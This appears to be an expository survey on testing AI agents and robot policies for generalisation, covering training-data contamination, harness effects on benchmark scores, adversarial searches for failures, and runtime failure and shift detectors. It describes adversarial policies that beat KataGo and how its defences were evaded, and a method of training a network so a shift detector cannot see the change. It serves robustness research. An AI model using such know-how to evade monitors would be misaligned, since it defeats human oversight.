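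Researchers who fine-tune a model know which environments they used, but they can rarely inspect its pretraining text, even if they can download the model. That text may therefore describe a test environment that was left out of the reinforcement learning. ALFWorld and WebShop, a simulated online shop, were public by 2022, while the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models in several of the studies below date from 2024. Their pretraining text could include the benchmarks' instructions, papers that quote them and transcripts of other agents attempting the tasks.

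### New to which stage of training

When a paper calls a task "new" or "unseen", it may mean any of the following:

- The task is *new relative to fine-tuning*. It did not occur in the examples or the reinforcement learning that the researchers added, which they can check.
- The task is *new relative to all training*. Nothing equivalent occurred at any stage, including pretraining. Outsiders can hardly ever establish this.
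- The task is *new in wording only*. The agent has practised the same task under another description, such as "chill the mug" instead of "cool the mug".

Developers who screen their own training data make similar distinctions. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on two language models, includes instructions for an automated judge that compares training examples with test questions. The judge checks for direct copies, for training problems whose solution yields the test answer, and for "method leakage", where both problems are solved by the same method and differ only in surface details or numbers. Whether method leakage invalidates a test depends on what the test is meant to show. An agent that applies a practised method to a differently worded task has generalised in a modest sense, but the result does not show that it could find the method itself.

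Indirect signs that a model is familiar with an environment are hard to interpret. One such sign is *perplexity*, which is low when a model predicts a text well. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, measured it for a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. Descriptions from ALFWorld had a perplexity of 6.0, while boards from Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, had a perplexity of 163.9. Each square on a Sokoban board holds one of only seven symbols, and a model that guessed evenly among them would have a perplexity of 7.

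Adding the coordinates of the player, box and target in words reduced Sokoban's perplexity to 19.6. The rules of the puzzle had not changed, so perplexity measures how familiar the notation is. A model may have been trained on many explanations of Sokoban and still be bad at predicting a grid of punctuation marks. Low perplexity does not prove earlier exposure to a benchmark either, since ordinary English is easy to predict even in unseen text.

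### Training in one environment, testing in another

Even if the pretraining data are unknown, researchers can measure what a known stage of reinforcement learning added by testing the same model before and after it. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) did this for Qwen2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters on WebShop, ALFWorld, SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (crafting items from Minecraft) and BabyAI (a grid world). Each score is an average over eight attempts per task.

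They split the tasks within an environment into easy and hard ones according to how often the 7B model solved them before training. Training on easy WebShop tasks alone raised that model's score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5, but training on easy SearchQA questions alone raised its score on hard ones only from 10.4 to 21.1. One plausible reason is that the untrained model failed many WebShop tasks because it did not know how to use the shop, which easy tasks can teach just as well. Many hard SearchQA questions may instead need knowledge or search skills that easy ones do not teach.

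Scores in other environments changed much less. The table shows the 7B model's scores, with training environments in the rows and test environments in the columns.

| Trained on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of them | 28.59 | 31.19 | 33.63 | 26.56 | 67.00 |
| WebShop | 86.50 | 33.28 | 40.75 | 24.13 | 79.21 |
| SearchQA | 47.07 | 46.12 | 35.25 | 16.75 | 80.33 |
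| TextCraft | 38.30 | 32.19 | 80.88 | 31.50 | 77.95 |
| ALFWorld | 34.31 | 29.59 | 36.13 | 92.00 | 72.91 |
| BabyAI | 10.25 | 29.41 | 39.25 | 28.13 | 88.79 |

Training the 7B model in one environment raised its score there by 41 points on average and its score in the other environments by 3.44 points. The changes in the other environments ranged from −18 to +18 points, and 15 of the 20 were positive. For the 3B model, the average gains were 51 and 3.32 points. The first row gives the scores before this training, which are needed to interpret the other rows. For example, an agent trained on SearchQA scored 80.33 in BabyAI, but the model already scored 67.00 there.

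The worst result was the drop in WebShop score from 28.59 to 10.25 after training on BabyAI. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues conclude that the agent came to depend on this list. This interface shortcut cannot be the whole explanation, because the same agent improved slightly in TextCraft and ALFWorld, which, like WebShop, do not list the actions. The 3B model's WebShop score also rose after BabyAI training, from 15.30 to 28.36. Removing the list from BabyAI during training would test the explanation directly.

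### What Sokoban preserved in SciWorld

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) asked in *Paying Less Generalization Tax* which training environments best preserve an agent's skills in other environments. They trained Llama-3.1-8B in one environment at a time and tested it in the others, with three random seeds. Their most demanding environment was SciWorld, a simulated laboratory with more actions and longer tasks than ALFWorld. The original model solved almost none of its tasks, so they first fine-tuned the model on expert demonstrations from SciWorld, mixed with the model's own attempts at ALFWorld and WebShop. The table gives success rates in per cent after this fine-tuning and after further reinforcement learning.

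| Reinforcement learning in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (after warm-up) | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 |

The paper highlights that training on Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, generalised better to SciWorld than training on ALFWorld, although ALFWorld is more realistic and more similar to SciWorld. However, both lowered the SciWorld score, from 18.0 to 13.0 after training on Sokoban and to 10.0 after training on ALFWorld. All twelve scores in environments other than the training one are below their starting points. SciWorld was also new only in the reinforcement learning stage, because the warm-up had included expert demonstrations from it.

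Liu and colleagues suggest that training preserves other skills better when observations contain a lot of information and tasks need long plans. They measured information by the number of characters in an observation, which averaged 1,572 in ALFWorld and 3,114 in Sokoban. They measured planning complexity by the average number of steps, counting each failure as 50. The averages were 44.0 for Sokoban, 43.5 for SciWorld and 42.0 for ALFWorld, so "high" and "medium" planning complexity differ by only about two steps. Because there were only four environments, many other properties could explain the ranking, and Liu and colleagues call their evidence indicative.

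An intervention gives better evidence for the first property. In half of the training episodes, the team added irrelevant text to the observations, such as a remark about the colour of a wall. When training started from the warmed-up model, this raised the combined score in the other environments by 7% after ALFWorld training, 33% after WebShop training and 6% after Sokoban training. Most of these scores were still below their starting points, so the added text mainly made the declines smaller.

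The same study shows how much earlier exposure matters. Liu and colleagues repeated some of the training from a model that had skipped the warm-up and had only a short run of reinforcement learning in WebShop. After Sokoban training, this model's WebShop score fell from 34.4 to 15.0, while the warmed-up model's fell from 38.3 to 34.0. The warm-up had left out Sokoban, and WebShop training lowered the warmed-up model's Sokoban score from 14.1 to 9.0 but barely changed the other model's (12.5 to 12.8).

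The WebShop part of the warm-up contained only the model's own attempts, not filtered for success. If that much exposure can change a transfer result so strongly, differences in unknown pretraining data could too. A ranking of training environments from one model may therefore not hold for another.

### Held-out tasks and repeated attempts

A narrower test keeps the same environment but holds out some types of task. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B on four types of ALFWorld task, including heating an object and putting it somewhere. They held out two others, cooling an object and placing two objects. The table gives success rates in per cent.

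| Method | Heating (trained) | Cooling (held out) | Two objects (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 44.8 | 42.8 | 21.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 86.6 | 58.1 | 36.0 |
| Meta-reinforcement learning | 89.5 | 81.0 | 50.2 |

Cooling an apple takes much the same steps as heating one, with a fridge in place of a microwave. Yet ordinary reinforcement learning raised success by 42 points on heating, a trained task, and by only 15 on cooling, a held-out one, so part of what the agent learned was specific to the trained tasks. Cooling food in a fridge is also hardly new to a model pretrained on web text. The experiment therefore shows that training on some household tasks helps with others when the model has already learned from pretraining what a fridge does.

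In the *meta-reinforcement learning* version, the agent has up to three attempts at each task and writes a reflection after a failure. Training also rewards early attempts for helping later ones succeed. In the game MineSweeper, this agent solved 44.1% of tasks on the first attempt and 74.4% within three, while the best agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning rose only from 52.0% to 55.1%. A test that allows one attempt would therefore favour a different method from a test that allows three. The second and third attempts are also no longer strictly zero-shot.

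Ordinary reinforcement learning can even reduce the chance of solving a task within several attempts. Chen and colleagues trained the 1.5B Qwen2.5 model on Sokoban. Its success rate on one attempt rose from 16.3% to 25.6%, but the share of puzzles it solved at least once in eight attempts fell from 47.3% to 34.0%. If the one-attempt rate is roughly the average over those eight attempts, the model became more consistent and less varied, and its success rate per attempt on the puzzles it solved at least once rose from about a third to about three quarters.

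Chen and colleagues attribute this to unfamiliar states, because both measures rose in ALFWorld and WebShop. The effect varies more than their summary suggests. In FrozenLake, another grid game, success within eight attempts fell for all four small models they trained, but in Sokoban it fell clearly for only one and rose for two. Each result comes from a single training run.

The number of attempts allowed can change which agent looks better, as in the example of the two cupboards. Testers should therefore report success on the first attempt and within a stated number of attempts, both before and after fine-tuning.

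### The harness as part of the test

A language model needs a *harness* to open a file or click a button. The harness is the software that supplies the model's tools, memory, prompts and observations. A different harness might rename an action or shorten the history the model can read. This is a change of environment if "policy" means the model alone, and a change of policy if it means the model and harness together. In both cases, the score measures how the model and harness perform together.

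Bai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, studied this kind of change systematically. They divided a harness into its system prompt, tool interface, observations, management of past context, and workflow. Each component had three versions. For example, the tool interface used the original tool names, related names, or meaningless identifiers. This gives $3^5 = 243$ complete harnesses, of which they used 18 for training and another 18 for testing.

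They chose the 18 training harnesses so that every pair of settings from two different components occurred exactly twice. Each test harness therefore combined familiar pairs of settings in a new way, which makes this a mild test of combinatorial generalisation. They also tested separately on Claude Code, a commercial harness outside the set of 243. The table gives the success rates of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on ClawGym-Bench, a benchmark of office-like tasks with files.

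| Training | Basic harness | 18 held-out combinations | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 34.80 | 37.56 |
| Basic harness only | 59.82 | 48.12 | 46.02 |
| 18 varied harnesses | 59.63 | 58.60 | 49.62 |

An agent trained with one harness lost almost 12 points on the held-out combinations. Varied training reduced this loss to one point and barely lowered the score in the basic harness. In Claude Code, the agent with varied training still scored 10 points lower than in the basic harness, though it did better there than the agent trained with one harness. Varied training thus generalised much better here to new combinations of known settings than to an external harness.

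The 10 points may partly reflect how well Claude Code suits these tasks. Training an agent through Claude Code would show how much better a model could do with it. Qwen3's earlier training may also have included text from similar tools, so we can be sure only that the added reinforcement learning did not use Claude Code.

The choice of training harnesses mattered as well as their number. With the same training budget, a smaller Qwen3 model did worse after training on all 243 harnesses than on the selected 18, even though the 243 included the test combinations. Bai and colleagues averaged over three evaluation runs, which do not measure variation between training runs. But training on varied harnesses consistently worked better than training on one, across two model sizes, two learning algorithms and three benchmarks.

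### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

The harness can change a score by more than the difference between many models. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The agent has to explore, work out the goal and rules, and reach the goal in few actions compared with people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, reports that the new model's best score was 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with a "Provider Adapter".

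In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. The two best scores came from runs with different amounts of reasoning, so the full table allows a cleaner comparison.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
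| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At maximum effort, the harness accounts for a difference of 36 percentage points. Both columns describe the same model on the same set of games, so the difference is not progress over time. The TNW press article *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% of OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the comparable increase is from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large.

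OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported in July that the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. This is the developer's own account, and the published comparison does not separate the effects of the two settings.

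OpenAI also says that it trains its models with their earlier reasoning available. For a model trained this way, the official Standard harness differs from training conditions, so a low score could come from unfamiliar games, the unfamiliar loss of memory, or both. If OpenAI trained Astra this way, the adapter is the better test of how Astra handles new games, because the Standard harness also tests whether Astra can preserve what it needs in written notes.

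ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a minimal interface that is the same for every provider and supplies all the information needed to solve the games. The harness is suitable for comparing models, and the adapter for measuring what one provider's model can do with that provider's own features. ARC Prize now reports results from both. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize does not conclude that Astra is AGI, because the games are deterministic and have closed-ended rules and goals.

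### Which remedy supports which claim

A private test supports the claim that an agent did not memorise the answers. The benchmark's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes a public demonstration set, a semi-private set for models that run on a provider's servers, and a fully private set for a competition. Both of Astra's scores come from semi-private games, which carry a small risk of leakage because the provider receives them. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports the same risk for the previous version of the benchmark.

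Developers can practise on the public games or build similar ones, so keeping the test games private does not make the type of task new. ARC-AGI-3 reduces this problem by leaving some of the private games' mechanics out of the public set. Astra's result is therefore good evidence that it can work out unpublished games of this kind, but not that its training contained nothing similar.

If an environment is created after a model has been trained, the model's training data cannot contain a direct copy of it. *PotARCin* (2026) introduced 50 new hand-made puzzles partly because developers had reportedly trained o3 and Claude Opus 4.6 on the public training tasks of an older ARC benchmark. But new puzzles in an old format can still require methods that a model practised in training. Once the puzzles are public, as these now are, later models may also be trained on them. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable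 World Models, Simplification, and Verification to Solve ARC-AGI-3?* (2026) tested agents on the 25 public games and notes that two of its models were released after those games. It hid the benchmark's name, but notes that a model might still recognise a game from how it looks or behaves.

Changing an agent's interface can provide evidence of what the agent relies on. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) describes a test that renames the actions and tools but keeps the goals, dynamics and rewards the same. A wrapper translates the new names and rejects the old ones, so the agent cannot use memorised commands. If its score does not fall, the agent does not depend on the original names, though it may still be familiar with the underlying task. A lower score may mean that the agent memorised the old names or that the new names are less informative. Replacing "open" with a synonym,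 which keeps the meaning, and then with a random string helps to separate these explanations.

Disclosing training tasks supports the claim that a test is new relative to fine-tuning. *WorkBorne* (2026), which creates training tasks for agents from traces of real work, compared its training instructions with those of three benchmarks. It searched for shared word sequences, inspected the 33 most similar pairs and found no overlapping tasks. It also reported how its 15,485 training records were distributed across harnesses, which readers need to know to judge claims about harness shift. A search for shared words can miss tasks that use the same method but are described differently, and it does not examine the base model's earlier training.

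A tester can claim that a task is new relative to *all* of an agent's training only if the developers open every stage of that training to inspection and somebody searches it for equivalent tasks as well as matching text. Without this, the tester can still claim that a specified round of fine-tuning improved performance in an environment that round did not include.

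## Searching for circumstances nobody listed

New environments and private games make it unlikely that an agent has memorised its test, but someone still has to think of the test. The designer of a perturbation suite chooses which factors to vary and over what ranges. Even if the mug-fetching robot copes with every lamp, camera and mug on the list, we still don't know what it will do at a table five centimetres lower than usual.

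Intuition is a poor guide to which circumstances to test. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) studied a robot arm that had learned to grasp objects from more than 3,000 demonstrations. Its success rate fell from about 65% to about 10% after a small change in table height, but stayed roughly the same when a person stood unusually close. A designer might have expected the opposite, because the demonstrations varied where the objects lay on the table, and so might have tested for people but not for table height.

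### What a run of successes shows

Suppose the robot fetches the mug in 300 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate were $p$, the probability of such a run would be $(1-p)^{300}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this probability has dropped to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For $n = 300$ the bound is 0.99%. Three hundred attempts in ten kitchens would not support it, because they are not independent.

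The bound also applies only to the distribution the tester drew the trials from. Suppose every trial used a table of standard height, but 5% of customers have lower tables, where the robot always fails. Its failure rate in use could then be about 6%, and the tester would never discover this by running more trials at standard tables.

Ruling out rare failures takes a very large number of trials, even within the right distribution. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) give the example of a car company for which one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company would have to test for at least 100 million miles, and by the formula above, it would need about 300 million miles without an accident for 95% confidence.

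Rare failures are also hard to find in simulation. Uesato and colleagues trained simulated humanoids to stand without falling, and a typical agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A tester would need to run about 330,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, more than the 300,000 episodes used for training. In a test of 300 episodes, the chance of seeing no falls would be 99.7%.

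### How an adversarial search works

In an *adversarial search*, the tester tries to make the policy fail instead of waiting for failures to turn up. The search has four steps:

1. Define the permitted changes. For the robot, these might be any table height from 60 to 90 centimetres and any position of the mug. Without limits, the search may produce a mug glued to the table.
2. Search for cases in which the policy fails, using the results of earlier trials to choose the next ones.
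3. Check that each failure is realistic and that the task was still solvable, for example by letting a person control the robot in the same scene. Repeating the trial shows whether the failure was a one-off.
4. Try the failing cases on policies trained from new random seeds. Failures that recur are probably due to the training method or the data. The tester should also run a new search on the retrained policies, because they may have lost one weakness and gained another.

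The second step is difficult when failures are so rare that there is almost no data to guide the search. Uesato and colleagues solved this by using failures from earlier in training, when the agents were weaker. They trained a network to predict the probability of failure from the stage of training and the starting condition, such as the humanoid's pose or the shape of the track in a driving simulator. To test a finished agent, they drew many starting conditions, ran the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

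The table gives the expected number of episodes up to the first failure, as the median over five agents with the range in brackets.

| Method | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1,000 (200–2,700) | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) |
| Learned failure predictor | 5 (3–11) | 33 (19–56) |

For the humanoid, this reduced the median search time from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. A simpler method, which retries the starting conditions that caused failures in training, needed a median of 10,000 humanoid episodes. For one agent, none of those starting conditions led to a failure.

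The predictor helps only if the finished agent fails in similar ways to its earlier versions. Uesato and colleagues also drew every starting condition from the training distribution, so their search finds rare failures under familiar conditions but does not find new kinds of circumstances.

### From a failure to a failure rate

A search can show that a failure exists, but the share of searched cases that fail is not the failure rate in use. Suppose 1% of the starting conditions a robot meets in use are hard, and it fails in 10% of the hard ones and never in the others. Its failure rate in use is 0.1%. A tester who takes half of 1,000 trials from the hard conditions will see about 50 failures, a rate of 5%.

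The tester can correct for this if the ordinary frequency of each condition is known. Let $p(x)$ be the ordinary probability of condition $x$ and $q(x)$ its probability in the test, and let $C_i$ be 1 if trial $i$ fails and 0 otherwise. The estimated failure rate is

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, C_i$$

In the example, each failure has a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, so 50 failures in 1,000 trials give the correct rate of 0.1%. The test must give every condition that can cause a failure some chance of being drawn.

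Using their failure predictor to choose $q$, Uesato and colleagues needed 15,000 humanoid episodes to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence, while random testing needed 510,000. Random testing also made it hard to choose between agents, because 36 of the 50 saved versions of the humanoid never fell and so could not be ranked against each other.

Testers can't make this correction for a circumstance that nobody listed, because they don't know its $p(x)$. A tester who happens to find the low table can report that the robot fails there, but needs data on customers' tables to say how often that failure will happen.

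### A Go program that loses to a weak opponent

In the board game Go, players surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo, a freely available program, plays Go far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for weaknesses in KataGo by training an opponent, the *adversary*, against a frozen copy of it. The permitted changes were the legal moves. The adversary could query KataGo's network to predict its replies, but had no access to the network's parameters.

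One adversary won 99.9% of its games against the Go program KataGo, which was playing without look-ahead search, by getting it to pass too early. Wang and colleagues added a rule that prevented this, and the same adversary lost all 1,000 games against the repaired version. They then trained a second adversary against that version. This one got KataGo to form a ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. It won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, which makes KataGo much stronger than the best human players, and 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million. Training the second adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

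Human amateurs beat the adversary, so the task was clearly solvable. Two other superhuman programs shared the weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from the game records and, without a computer's help, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from ring positions. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new version. After more training against defended versions, the adversary won 47% of its games.

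*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence, along with two other defences. The first of those two alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, a different kind of image network, in case the convolutional network was causing the weakness. The table shows how newly trained adversaries did against each defence.

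| Defence | Adversary's strategy | Search steps per move for the defender | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 version | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 version | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 version | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, last adversary of the series | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained adversary | Ring | 512 | 81% |
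| Nine rounds, separately trained adversary | Ring | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" strategy, the adversary induces KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, which later lets the adversary revive one of its groups that had seemed lost.

The defences worked well against known adversaries. After nine rounds, KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries in the series, but the separately trained one beat it at 512 search steps, with less than 5% of the computation used for the defended program. The new rings differed from the old ones in size and in the stones inside them, which makes little difference to a human player. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks are not the cause, and suspect training by self-play, in which a program meets only opponents that play as it does. The defences increased the computation needed for an attack, and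 the fall from 81% to 4% shows that more search can defeat some attacks. Testing a repair requires a new search for failures, because replaying the old failure shows only whether the program has learned that one case.

### Predicting a robot's failures

A real robot cannot make thousands of attempts in changed kitchens, so Majumdar and colleagues developed RoboART, which predicts how a policy will perform under a change before anyone tests the policy under that change. An image-editing model alters camera images from the start of ordinary episodes, for example by adding a bin or making the lighting blue, and a vision-language model discards edits that do not match the request. The policy's own network converts each edited image into a vector. If the vector is too far from those of the most similar training images, the image counts as anomalous.

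The method sets the threshold so that about 65% of ordinary images count as normal, matching the robot's success rate under ordinary conditions. The predicted success rate under a change is the share of edited images that count as normal.

Majumdar and colleagues checked the predictions in more than 500 real trials, covering two policies and twelve changes. The correlation between the predicted and real rankings of the changes was 0.8 for one policy and 0.7 for the other, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The predicted success rates were off by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. The paper describes 19 points as roughly the noise to expect from about 20 trials per change. However, chance in the real trials alone would produce an average difference of at most about 9 points, so the predictions for that policy probably contain real errors.

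The predictions were still useful for choosing new training data. The team collected about 100 demonstrations in each of the three conditions where one policy was predicted to perform worst. Retraining improved its success rate two- to sevenfold in those conditions, and two- to fivefold under other lighting and background colours. But people had chosen the twelve changes, and the method cannot predict the effect of a change that leaves the image the same, such as a heavier object.

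Other researchers use *world models*, networks that generate the camera images that would follow from a robot's actions, so a policy can act in a generated scene. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) reports that predicted success rates correlated strongly with real ones, especially for new backgrounds and distracting objects. Testers in that study also found potentially unsafe behaviour in generated scenes and reproduced it on real robots. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 between predicted and real success rates for six policies. However, its world model received each policy's sequence of actions, so the policies did not have to react to generated images.

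*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives seven world models a harder task, which is to reproduce the drop in a policy's success rate between two nearby conditions, such as two positions of a basket. It compares the drop in each world model with the drop in a conventional simulator. In one simulator, RoboTwin, 95.2% of the world models' responses understated the drop. A world model can therefore rank policies well and still miss the condition, such as a particular table height, at which a policy starts to fail.

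### Detecting a shift during operation

Monitoring software can look for changes that nobody predicted. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (Majumdar, 2025) uses a *conformal martingale*, which works like a gambler betting against the claim that all the data come from one distribution. In the paper's example, a simulated robot receives 300 demonstrations of placing a red block in a bowl. The colours of the table and bowl change slightly after the 100th and 200th demonstrations.

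For each new image, the detector measures the distance to the most similar image so far. It then ranks this distance among the corresponding distances for all the images so far, which gives a number $u$ between 0 and 1. If nothing has changed, every value of $u$ is equally likely and no betting strategy makes money on average. After a colour change, the ranks are no longer uniform, and a gambler who bets on the new pattern can profit. For example, suppose each bet multiplies the gambler's capital by $2u$, which averages 1 when $u$ is uniform. Five ranks of 0.95 in a row would turn a capital of 1 into about 25.

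The alarm goes off when the capital exceeds $1/\alpha$. If nothing has changed, the probability that this *ever* happens is at most $\alpha$, so a threshold of 20 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%. In Majumdar's experiment, the detector reacted quickly to the first colour change.

The new table and bowl colours did not affect the network that located the block for picking, since the block stayed red. The network that chose where to place the block did much worse when the test colours differed more strongly from the training colours, so the detector's alarm would have been useful only for placing. Majumdar then trained the placing network so that the detector could no longer find the colour changes in its internal features, and the network coped with the test colours. He notes that this might not help if the amount of red changed, because the training colours had varied only in green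 and blue.

### Detecting failures instead of novelty

Unfamiliar input often does no harm. In *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Lee and Har (2026) tested the π0.5 robot model on LIBERO-PRO tasks in which the objects' appearance had been changed. It succeeded in 97.8% of Spatial tasks and 93.6% of Object tasks. The model also failed on familiar input, about 5% of the time on the unaltered tasks of the Long suite. A mirrored camera can even cause failures without changing the distribution of images.

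A policy may remain confident even when it is about to fail. When it lost to the ring strategy, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

Lee and Har's detector, PFD, makes four copies of the policy by adding small random changes to some of the network's weights, then compares their planned movements with those of the original. The idea is that training has fixed the right movement firmly in familiar situations, so small changes to the weights matter little, while in poorly learned situations the copies diverge. The robot always follows the original policy. The level of disagreement that triggers an alarm is set using 50 successful runs under familiar conditions.

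The table compares PFD with four other detectors. AUROC is the probability that a failed run gets a higher warning score than a successful one, so guessing would give 0.5. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures that set off the alarm and the share of successes that do not. The simulated results are averages over 12 kinds of altered task, with 6,000 runs in total.

| Detector | What it measures | AUROC, simulation | Balanced accuracy, simulation | AUROC, real robot | Balanced accuracy, real robot |
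|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA-KMeans | Novelty of internal features | 0.625 | 0.568 | 0.822 | 0.733 |
| RND | Novelty of internal features | 0.736 | 0.630 | 0.948 | 0.908 |
| ACE | Spread of sampled movements | 0.843 | 0.706 | 0.716 | 0.725 |
| Sampling | Variance of sampled movements | 0.814 | 0.712 | 0.803 | 0.800 |
| PFD | Disagreement between altered copies | 0.866 | 0.760 | 0.862 | 0.825 |

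PFD had the best averages in simulation, but its AUROC ranged from 0.640 to 0.961 across the kinds of task. The novelty detector RND did better than PFD on the real robot, which was trained with a green cup and then had to pick up a black one. Lee and Har suggest that novelty is more closely related to failure when there is only one task in a constrained setting. The robot test had only 50 runs, 20 of which failed.

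The threshold guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most 5% only for successful runs under familiar conditions. After a shift, that guarantee no longer holds, and even a fairly good detector can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose it catches 76% of failures and raises no alarm in 76% of successful runs. If 5% of runs fail, only about one alarm in seven will be correct.

Requiring two kinds of evidence can reduce false alarms. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes FIPER, which raises an alarm only if the observations are unfamiliar and the policy's planned actions are also unusually varied. This avoids many alarms in unfamiliar but successful runs, and FIPER still predicted 91% of failures. If a failure could injure someone, the paper suggests raising the alarm on either signal alone. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) instead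 combines inconsistent robot actions with lack of progress on the task, which can also reveal failures when conditions seem normal.

### What four kinds of evidence can estimate

| Method | What it can estimate | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | The failure rate for the distribution sampled | Circumstances outside that distribution, and very rare failures within it |
| Adversarial search | Whether a failure exists among the permitted changes, and how much effort it takes to find | Failures beyond the permitted changes or the search budget |
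| Outsiders' undisclosed tests | Performance on changes the developers could not prepare for | Circumstances the outsiders did not think of either |
| Field observation | The failure rate in actual use, including circumstances nobody listed | Failures that have not happened yet or that nobody recorded |

An unsuccessful adversarial search shows only that one search method with one budget found nothing. After nine rounds of defence, for example, KataGo would have looked safe to a tester who tried only the earlier adversaries.

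Keeping tests secret from the developers reduces their influence over what is on the list. If outsiders independently devise 20 kinds of change and the robot copes with all of them, the zero-failure formula gives an upper bound of 14% on the share of such changes that would make it fail. This bound applies to the changes these outsiders tend to invent, not to the share of episodes in customers' kitchens that would end in failure. Once the developers know the tests, the outsiders need new ones, as with any test shift.

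Field observation is the only one of the four that automatically includes unlisted circumstances in their real proportions. It requires complete records of failures and of how often people used the system, and users suffer the consequences of each failure. The failure rate can also change as people's behaviour changes. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the ring weakness before their search. After they published it, people used the strategy to beat several leading Go programs. A loss rate calculated from earlier games would have been too low for opponents who had learned the strategy.
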